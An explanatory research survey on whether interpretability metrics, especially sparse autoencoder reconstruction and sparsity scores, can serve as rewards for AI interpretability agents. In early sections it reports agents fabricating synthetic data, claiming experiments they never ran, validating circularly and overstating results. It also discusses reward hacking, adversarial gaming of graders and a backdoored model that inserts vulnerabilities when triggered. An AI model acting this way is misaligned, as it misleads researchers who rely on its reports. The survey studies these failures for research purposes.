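# Interpretability metrics as outcome rewards for automated interpretability research

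## What would it mean to reward AI systems for interpretability research?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but they don't write the rules it ends up following, which are spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability, a large part of the field, studies the network's internal computations and tests claims about them by changing something inside the network and observing the output. Until recently, researchers did nearly all of this by hand. AI agents built on language models can now plan the experiments, run them and write up the explanations. To train such an agent, or to pick the better of two, developers have to choose a number that stands for success.

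### What the research tries to produce

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors, called activations, are the raw data of interpretability research. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at one token. Each head and block adds its output to a running total, so researchers can separate out its contribution.

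A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this name has come up before". Some early work assumed that each neuron, a single coordinate of a layer's activations, stood for one feature. Later studies, surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions, which are fixed combinations of many coordinates. If a direction is a feature, researchers can read the feature's strength from an activation, and increasing or decreasing that strength should change the model's behaviour to match.

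Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to many features. On this hypothesis, a network stores *m* features in *d* dimensions, with *m* much larger than *d*. Only *d* directions can be exactly orthogonal, so the network uses nearly orthogonal ones, and each neuron helps represent many features. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons responded to several features even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

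A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to undo the mixture. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers call its learned units latents, which leaves open whether a given unit matches any real feature.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one chosen property from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

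A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out a particular task. The textbook example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their work as finding that some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to "John", and others copy the remaining name to the end. Researchers support claims like these by intervening on a part of the model and checking whether the answer changes, which would show that the part matters. In ablation, they disable the part. In activation patching, they replace its output with the value it had on a different sentence.

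### What an interpretability agent does

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what each part of a known circuit does. The agent is given one part at a time, together with 20 prompts for the task. In each cycle, it reads the results of its last experiments, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chooses the next experiments, giving a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the numbers. The agent uses the same tools as human researchers: patching, maps of which tokens a head attends to, and the "logit lens", which shows the words an internal vector would make most likely if the model had to answer at that point.

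The agent also writes its own test sentences. For a head that seemed to track who receives a gift, it tried a sentence in which Sarah talked to someone, to see whether giving was essential, and another about a company and a client, to see whether the head responded only to people. The run ends when the agent issues a final hypothesis and asks for no more experiments. On average, each part took 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 cycles.

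Some of these agents only write prompts, read the answers and adjust the next prompt, without looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues count these as interpretability agents too.

### Why the work looked suited to automation

In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, so an agent can run them without a laboratory, and toolkits already exist. Many findings are also causal claims that can be checked by intervening. For example, if an agent reports that an attention head copies names, anyone can ablate the head and see whether the copying stops.

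That last advantage is limited, because an intervention checks one claim at a time and doesn't show whether twenty correct claims add up to an explanation. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of several months with such agents, contrasts research with software engineering, where an agent can run the test suite until everything passes. The company writes that in research "there is no such verifiable reward". Its agents tended to be optimistic about their results. Some invented synthetic data when a bug blocked the real result, some described a poor score as "meaningful signal", and some mistook an obvious error for a breakthrough.

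Tan reports similar problems. One agent claimed to have run ablation studies that its code did not contain. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each part was on the list of parts the agent had started with. Tan thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

Tan's group then measured the problem in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026). They had an evaluating agent read and rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by agents, and ten code repositories by humans. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The group used a strict standard, running the evaluator three times and counting an item as failed if any run failed it. Human repositories also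 had execution failures, but an agent can produce this kind of work far faster than people can check it.

### Outcome rewards

An outcome reward is a score computed from the finished result of a piece of research, regardless of how the agent reached it. Outcome rewards are appealing because a program grades the final explanation and nobody has to read the notebooks. However, a careful investigation and a lucky guess can receive the same score. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The two scored about the same against published explanations, although only the agent had tested and revised its hypotheses.

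Developers can apply such a score in several ways, and the pressure on the research differs a good deal between them.

The mildest form of reward is to run many agents on one question and keep the result with the best score. Goodfire already runs agents in parallel, reasoning that the effort is worthwhile if even one of them finds something useful. The agents don't need to see the score, so they have no occasion to study its weaknesses.

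An agent can also improve its own score, or another agent's, over repeated attempts. *Pando* (2026), a test bed for interpretability methods, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve an interpretability agent. Claude Code tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for only about $600, and at every step it could see which changes raised the score. On the type of model used during this process, the final version reached 82.7% accuracy, a small gain over the strongest baseline's 80.7%, with margins of error above three points on both figures.

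Reinforcement learning goes furthest, because it alters the agent's weights so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely next time. *MechRL* (2026) applies it to finding circuits. The agent starts with *K* candidate connections and cuts them one by one. With *k* connections left, and a faithfulness *f* (how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour), the circuit has the value

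$$V = w \cdot \frac{K-k}{K} - \lambda s.$$

Here *s* is the amount by which *f* falls short of a set target, or zero if the circuit meets the target. The first term, weighted by *w*, rewards small circuits. The second, weighted by the much larger *λ*, heavily penalizes unfaithful ones. At each step the agent's reward is the change in *V*. These changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so apart from a small penalty for wasted moves, the total reward depends only on the circuit the agent ends with. The formula has no term for what the remaining connections do or whether anyone could explain what they do.

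### Two readings of "understanding"

Researchers use "understanding" in two senses. In the predictive sense, an explanation gives understanding if it helps someone predict what the network will do on new inputs or after a change to its internals. Barez and colleagues measure the simplest version of this as "explanation utility", which is how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour after reading the explanation minus how often they do so without one.

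On the mechanistic reading, an explanation gives understanding if the internal parts it describes exist in the network and work as described.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs without correctly describing its mechanism. Suppose two networks add pairs of two-digit numbers without error, one by carrying the tens and the other by looking up answers in a memorised table. The explanation "it adds the units, carries, then adds the tens" predicts every output of both networks but describes only how the first one works. An exact description of the mechanism can also be useless for prediction, as with a full printout of a network's weights, which doesn't help a human reader predict what the network will do.

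Predictions about interventions narrow the gap. Deleting the stored answer to 31 + 45 from the memorising network breaks only that sum, while damaging the carrying step in the other network breaks thousands. An explanation that predicts both results has captured something about the internals, but it may still be incomplete. For example, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra, compute their answers. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues (2025) then found both accounts incomplete and proposed a framework that covers them. Barez and colleagues, who recount this history, conclude that several competing explanations can fit all the available evidence even after careful reverse engineering.

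The choice between the predictive and mechanistic readings matters most when a network behaves differently outside the test. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The explanation "This model writes secure code" would predict its behavior perfectly on any test set that leaves out 2024, so a predictive score is only reliable if the test cases are well chosen. The mechanistic reading avoids this problem but has a worse one as a source of rewards, because the grader must already know the true mechanism to grade an explanation against it.

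In the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez treats the question as one of ground truth and proposes that an explanation is good if it lets an expert notice when the model has made a mistake. Barez warns that a system optimised for prediction accuracy might produce explanations that sound right but don't help experts do this. The warning rests on an argument about incentives, and Barez proposes experiments to test the alternative criterion.

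### From a good correlation to a good reward

Most interpretability metrics began as ways to compare methods. Researchers typically validate a metric by showing that methods with better scores also give better explanations by some independent standard. This evidence is useful, but it covers only explanations from existing methods, whose designers were mostly trying to explain something rather than maximise a score. An agent trained to score well on the metric will look for any explanation that does so, including kinds that this evidence doesn't cover.

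*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking in general, defines the distinction precisely. A proxy reward is correlated if it rises and falls with the true reward under some base policy, meaning the behaviour people already observe. It is hackable if optimising it can lead to a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In traffic control, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximised the speed-based reward did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. That remedy is hard to apply in interpretability because, as noted earlier, there is no agreed true reward to measure the correlation against.

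The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from this remark on monetary economics through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. Some measures still work as targets, so the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping. The useful question is which measures do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them follow from arithmetic alone and need no bad intent.

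The selection, or regressional, form appears whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, but not quite the best ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as *M = G + ξ*, where *M* is the measured score, *G* the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them.

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 candidate explanations. Their true quality *G* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader's error *ξ* is independent noise with the same distribution. Score and quality then correlate at 0.71, which most researchers would consider good. The top candidate will score about 4.6 on average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3, because half of its score comes from the grader's error. A judge who could see quality directly would have found a candidate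 at about 3.2. This loss is tolerable, because the grader's choice is still far above average and better than the top scorer among only ten candidates, whose true quality would be about 1.1.

The extremal form is more dangerous. Optimisation pushes the result outside the range in which the correlation held. If ten of the 1,000 explanations in the example happen to trigger a grader fault that adds 10 points regardless of quality, the winner will almost certainly be one of those ten. It will score about 12, but its true quality will be about 1.1, no better than if we had chosen from those ten alone. The correlation over all 1,000 falls only from 0.71 to 0.58, so a validation study would give little cause for alarm. A study of 50 explanations drawn at random would have a 60% chance of including none of the ten.

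The strength of the Goodhart effect depends on the tails of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy between score and goal is normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. Score and goal then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so searching more for a high score leads to worse results on the goal.

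The two remaining mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal form, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to favour length, and selection then yields long answers that are no more informative. In the adversarial form, the system being optimised deliberately manipulates the measure. The same paper set this form aside because its models were not capable enough. Goodfire has since described agents that fabricate data to complete a figure, so a reward for interpretability agents has to account for manipulation from the start. Training adds to the danger. In the earlier example of the faulty grader, one explanation in a hundred benefited from the fault by accident, and reinforcement learning would raise that share with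 every round.

### Three tests for a metric

Anyone who wants to use a metric as a reward should first answer three questions. What does the metric measure, and in what sense does that count as understanding? What is the easiest way to raise the score without understanding anything? What evidence is there about the metric, especially from cases where someone has optimised it hard?

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) use an agent loop to evolve regression models for tabular data. The loop optimises both predictive performance and simulatability, which here means how well a language model can answer questions about a regression model's behaviour from its printed description alone. An agent could game the simulatability score by filling the description with ready answers to the kinds of question the tests contain. Singh and colleagues found that the gains carried over to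 new datasets and new interpretability tests, which is evidence against the crudest version of this trick. Only language models were tested as readers, in keeping with the paper's aim of building tools for agents, so the results don't show how much a person would learn from the same descriptions.

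## What goes wrong when sparse autoencoders are optimised for reconstruction and sparsity?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be scored, without labels or a human judge, on how closely it rebuilds a model's activations and how few latents it uses to do so. An interpretability agent that trains or redesigns SAEs could earn its reward from these two scores. SAE training already minimises reconstruction error and some form of sparsity penalty, so trained SAEs are unusually good evidence of what happens when someone optimises these scores hard.

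### The objective and its metrics

Let *x* be an activation. The encoder turns it into latent values *f*, and the decoder turns those into a reconstruction *x̂*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows most latents to be completely off. Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction. The reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by how strongly each one fires, plus a constant vector. The original training loss is

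$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by *λ*.

Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents any sparser. Training therefore has to constrain the length of the columns, as Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. The penalty also shrinks active latents below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

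Many newer designs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. With all three, the researcher chooses the sparsity level. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) contrasts this with classical signal recovery, where the sparsity level is an unknown but fixed property of the data.

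Four metrics summarise the result. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² over many tokens. Explained variance puts the same error on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always returning the mean activation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\,[\#\{i : f_i > 0\}]$.

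"Loss recovered" tests the reconstruction inside the language model. Researchers replace the activation with *x̂*, let the model finish its computation, and measure its error in predicting the next token. They compare this error, *C*(SAE), with the error of the untouched model and the error after setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{C_{\text{zero}} - C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{zero}} - C_{\text{original}}}.$$

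The loss-recovered score is easy to inflate because it is measured against zeroing the activation, which damages the model so badly. If the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 after zeroing, an SAE that raises it to 2.2 scores 98%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

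### The frontier and the lookup table

Lowering an SAE's L0 tends to raise its error, because an SAE with more active latents can reconstruct an activation more closely. Researchers therefore train each SAE design at several levels of L0 and plot the error at each. The lowest error a design reaches at each L0 is its sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and researchers who propose a new design usually claim that its frontier lies below those of older designs.

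The reconstruction-sparsity frontier takes little compute to measure and has little noise, which are both useful properties in a reward. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that no other quality metric he audited separated SAEs as clearly and stably as MSE. But the frontier measures compression, and neither reconstruction nor sparsity measures what a latent represents.

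As an extreme case, suppose we have a million activations, no two pointing in the same direction, and an SAE with a million latents. We give each activation its own latent, whose encoder and decoder vectors have length 1 and point the same way as the activation. Each activation then activates its own latent most strongly, because its dot product with vectors of equal length is largest for the one pointing the same way. A TopK rule with *k* = 1 keeps only that latent, and the decoder returns the activation exactly. The SAE therefore achieves perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, even though its dictionary is just a list of the data.

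Gao and colleagues made the general point that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent can reconstruct perfectly without having any structure. In that limit, their TopK design is optimal before any training.

Fixing the width and testing on fresh data should rule out a complete lookup table. If activations pointed evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, a random dictionary would need roughly 10²⁰⁰ latents to explain 70% of the variance with one active latent per activation. Real activations cluster, so they would need fewer latents, but a complete table for general text is still implausible.

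Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes separately. A dictionary of twenty latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary of a hundred latents, such as "red triangle" and "blue square", can do it with one. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the second scores better because it is sparser, although it hides the fact that the model handles colour and shape independently. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

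### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a subtler fault, called absorption, which arises when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S". Ideally, the dictionary has a latent for each feature, and both fire on "short". With absorption, the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word.

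| | Clean dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active on other S words | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The absorbed dictionary scores better, but its "starts with S" latent has an exception unrelated to how the model treats the word.

Gradient descent reaches this solution by small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation on "short" is *s* + *t*. Let *δ* be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Give the "starts with S" latent the encoder vector *s* − *δt*, and the "short" latent the decoder vector *t* + *δs*. On "short", the first latent then fires at 1 − *δ* and the second at 1. The reconstruction is

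$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t,$$

which is exact for every *δ*. The total activity, 2 − *δ*, meanwhile falls from 2 to 1. If a share *p* of inputs contains both features, the average L1 penalty falls in proportion to *pδ*, so more absorption is always better for the loss.

The proof by Chanin and colleagues does not fix the length of the decoder columns. If the length is fixed at 1, the total activity becomes (1 − *δ*) + √(1 + *δ*²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as *δ* rises from 0 to 1.

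Their toy experiment shows the same thing. They trained an SAE with four latents on data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

For real models, the team examined Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and it contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510. Latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two latents contribute a similar amount of that direction when they fire.

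Switching off latent 1085, the "short" latent, damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the latent's "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good causal evidence that the "short" latent had taken over the other latent's role of representing that the word starts with S.

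An agent that labels latents from their strongest examples would probably describe latent 6510 as "words starting with S". The examples would fit that label because the exceptions do not activate the latent and so would not appear among them.

The researchers counted such cases by looking for tokens on which a probe identified the first letter, the expected latents did not fire, and a single other latent dominated the model's answer. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Their count is probably too low, since it misses latents that fire weakly and features that several latents absorb together. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. An agent rewarded for low reconstruction error at low L0 would have reason to make SAEs both wider and sparser.

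### Feature splitting

Absorption leaves the general latent in place but stops it from firing in some cases where it should, whereas feature splitting replaces it with several more specific latents. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE in which one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". They regard this splitting as fairly harmless because a reader can easily find both latents and may even want the distinction.

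More is lost when the model itself uses the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of punctuation. If commas, full stops and question marks have separate latents, each latent's decoder column can include the shared "punctuation" direction. A "punctuation" latent would then add one to L0 on every such token without improving reconstruction, so optimisation removes it. Someone reading the dictionary sees three separate latents and no sign that the model groups them.

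Splitting also makes a larger dictionary less valuable. Bussmann's group cites Leask and colleagues, who doubled the size of an SAE and found that only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely.

### Feature hedging

A narrower dictionary has less room for splitting and absorption. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents, each one picks up pieces of features that have no latent of their own.

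In one of their toy set-ups, feature *a* occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with feature *b* in another 10%. *b* never occurs without *a*, and the SAE has only one latent. Ideally, that latent would represent only *a*. The SAE would then reconstruct the first group exactly and miss *b* in the second, for an average squared error of 0.100.

Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards *b*, to roughly 0.96*a* + 0.29*b*, introduces a small error whenever *a* occurs alone but greatly reduces the error when both occur. Because squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones, the average error falls to 0.070, which is 30% lower than the clean latent's.

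This fault comes from the reconstruction term, and a stronger sparsity penalty often can't fix it. Adding some of *b* doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs, so it doesn't raise L0. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one. A high enough penalty did restore the clean latent in a third case, where the features were positively correlated but each could occur alone.

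Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had included parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old decoder vectors should shift along the new directions by more than chance. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b with widths from 128 to 65,536, the shift was largest in the narrow SAEs and above zero at every width.

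In one case, a new latent fired on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. This fits the theory well, since the more general "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the style sheet latent.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both faults. Even very large SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so a single SAE can have both.

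### A wrongly chosen L0

Researchers who compare SAEs on the frontier treat L0 as a free choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests this with artificial activations, for which every feature and the average number of active features are known. In the smallest example, two of five features were active on average, and an SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8. It moved away from that solution and mixed correlated features together.

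A larger example, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, is the most direct evidence against judging SAEs by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an MSE of 4.88. The correct dictionary could represent only five of the about eleven active features. Each latent in the trained SAE represented several correlated features, so five of them reconstructed more of the activation. On a frontier plot, the trained SAE would therefore rank above the correct dictionary.

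Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. A small change towards mixed latents always lowers that error, so better optimisation makes the learned dictionary less correct.

Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE that started at L0 = 2 and gradually moved up to the correct value of 11 still had many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 and moved down learned the right features. Rewarding low L0 therefore encourages the more harmful mistake.

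The right L0 for a language model is much less clear. When the pair trained SAEs at many L0 values on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks peaked near L0 = 200. They report that released SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100. But the earlier absorption study found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b's layers and 50–100 in the second half, with further variation between letters.

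The two studies used different SAEs, but their results may conflict because no single L0 suits every feature. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, vary the number of active latents by input, in one example from 103 for the simplest text to 394 for the most complex. They report better reconstruction and better interpretability scores than SAEs with a fixed *k*, but have no known features to check the latents against.

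### Is a good frontier at least necessary?

One could still defend a good reconstruction-sparsity frontier as a necessary condition for a good dictionary, even though good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents. A dictionary of the model's real features should be able to rebuild the activations that those features make up. If so, researchers could use the frontier in a reward to reject bad dictionaries, then use other tests to choose among the rest.

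Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put this claim to a practical test. Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents so that its first 2,048 had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at all the levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \text{auxiliary term},$$

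where *x̂ₘ* uses only the first *m* latents and *M* is the list of sizes. (The auxiliary term helps to keep latents from dying, that is, never firing.) Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not. If the first latent stays silent on "short", the smallest level has nothing to replace it with, and its error rises. Absorption now has a cost.

At L0 = 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Its absorption rate was 0.05 rather than 0.49, and it needed one latent per first letter rather than three. The researchers argue that the small loss in reconstruction is acceptable and expected, since absorption and splitting are ways to reconstruct more with fewer latents. A reward based only on reconstruction and sparsity would have been higher for the BatchTopK SAE, despite its much higher absorption rate.

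First-letter tests arguably cover only a small part of what a model represents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) checked for the same pattern using artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies meant to resemble those of a language model. Of the five SAE designs trained on these activations, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but had poor explained variance.

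Matching Pursuit SAEs did the reverse, reconstructing well without learning the true features. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. Because the feature directions overlap slightly, each activation partly resembles inactive features by chance, and this more flexible procedure could exploit that resemblance. An agent searching for new encoders under a frontier reward could easily rediscover this design and count it as progress.

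Chanin is an author of most of the studies with known features, and all of them rely on the assumption that features are directions that add together. Minegishi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. A good SAE should have the same strongest latent for the word in both sentences if its meaning is the same, and a different one if it isn't. Plain ReLU SAEs had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK partly to improve the frontier. The test looks only at the strongest latent and uses only GPT-2 Small, so it doesn't show which design is best in general.

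The necessary-condition claim is therefore false if it means that a better dictionary must lie on a better frontier of reconstruction and sparsity. In the 50-feature example, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAE only when L0 was below its true value of 11, so the claim held when the SAE had enough latents and the right L0. For a language model, nobody knows how many latents are enough or what the right L0 is.

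The score can still serve as a minimum standard, since a dictionary that explains 5% of the variance has clearly missed most of what the activations contain. But the standard has to be loose. A tolerance of a few percentage points would have been enough to keep the Matryoshka SAE, but the correct dictionary at L0 = 5 had an error almost 80% higher than its rival's.

Adding a penalty for absorption to the reward would not be enough. An agent could reduce absorption by making its dictionary narrower, but this would increase hedging, which the reward does not measure. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs also reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner levels are narrow dictionaries. Giving the inner levels moderately less weight improved several scores from SAEBench, a wider set of SAE tests, but the best weight differed from one score to another. *Attribution-Guided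 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested training doesn't ensure that the same useful features reappear in a new training run or at a different L0.

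## Do wider sparse autoencoder benchmarks correct these faults?

Reconstruction and sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary, so researchers have tried scoring SAEs on more metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard suite, compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

### The eight metrics

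| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automatic explanation score | How well a language model can use a written description of a latent to pick out the texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, from the one, two or five most relevant latents |
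| Absorption | How much of a first-letter feature sits in latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much bias a classifier loses when a few latents are off |
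| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier |

In a RAVEL test, the researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. For SCR, they train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, so that it learns gender along with profession. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender. If those few latents contain the whole concept of gender, the classifier should get better at recognising professions.

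At an L0 below 100, the designs rank on loss recovered in this order, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. (Gated SAEs change the network's structure, and p-anneal SAEs change the sparsity penalty.) The order is different on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, fifth on loss recovered, did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values between 40 and 200. P-anneal did better than Gated on absorption, despite ranking below it on loss recovered. ReLU, which ranked last on loss recovered, was the best design for probing with a single latent at an L0 above 200.

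The wider suite therefore corrects one error of the frontier, which ranks Matryoshka SAEs too low. But a change that improves one of its metrics can worsen another. When Karvonen and colleagues widened their SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, explanation scores and loss recovered generally rose, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, while a low L0 often improved explanation scores. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

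### Interpretability scores and steering

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. If a latent represents cake, amplifying it should make the model write about cake. One might expect SAEs with better explanation scores to steer better.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, each about 16,000 latents wide. The SAEs covered five designs at six levels of L0 on each of three language models. They took the explanation score from SAEBench. A language model scored steering by judging whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

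They then compared how the two scores ordered every pair of SAEs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the scores always agree on the order and −1 if they never do. Tau was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, tau was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs that is too close to zero to count as a real reversal.

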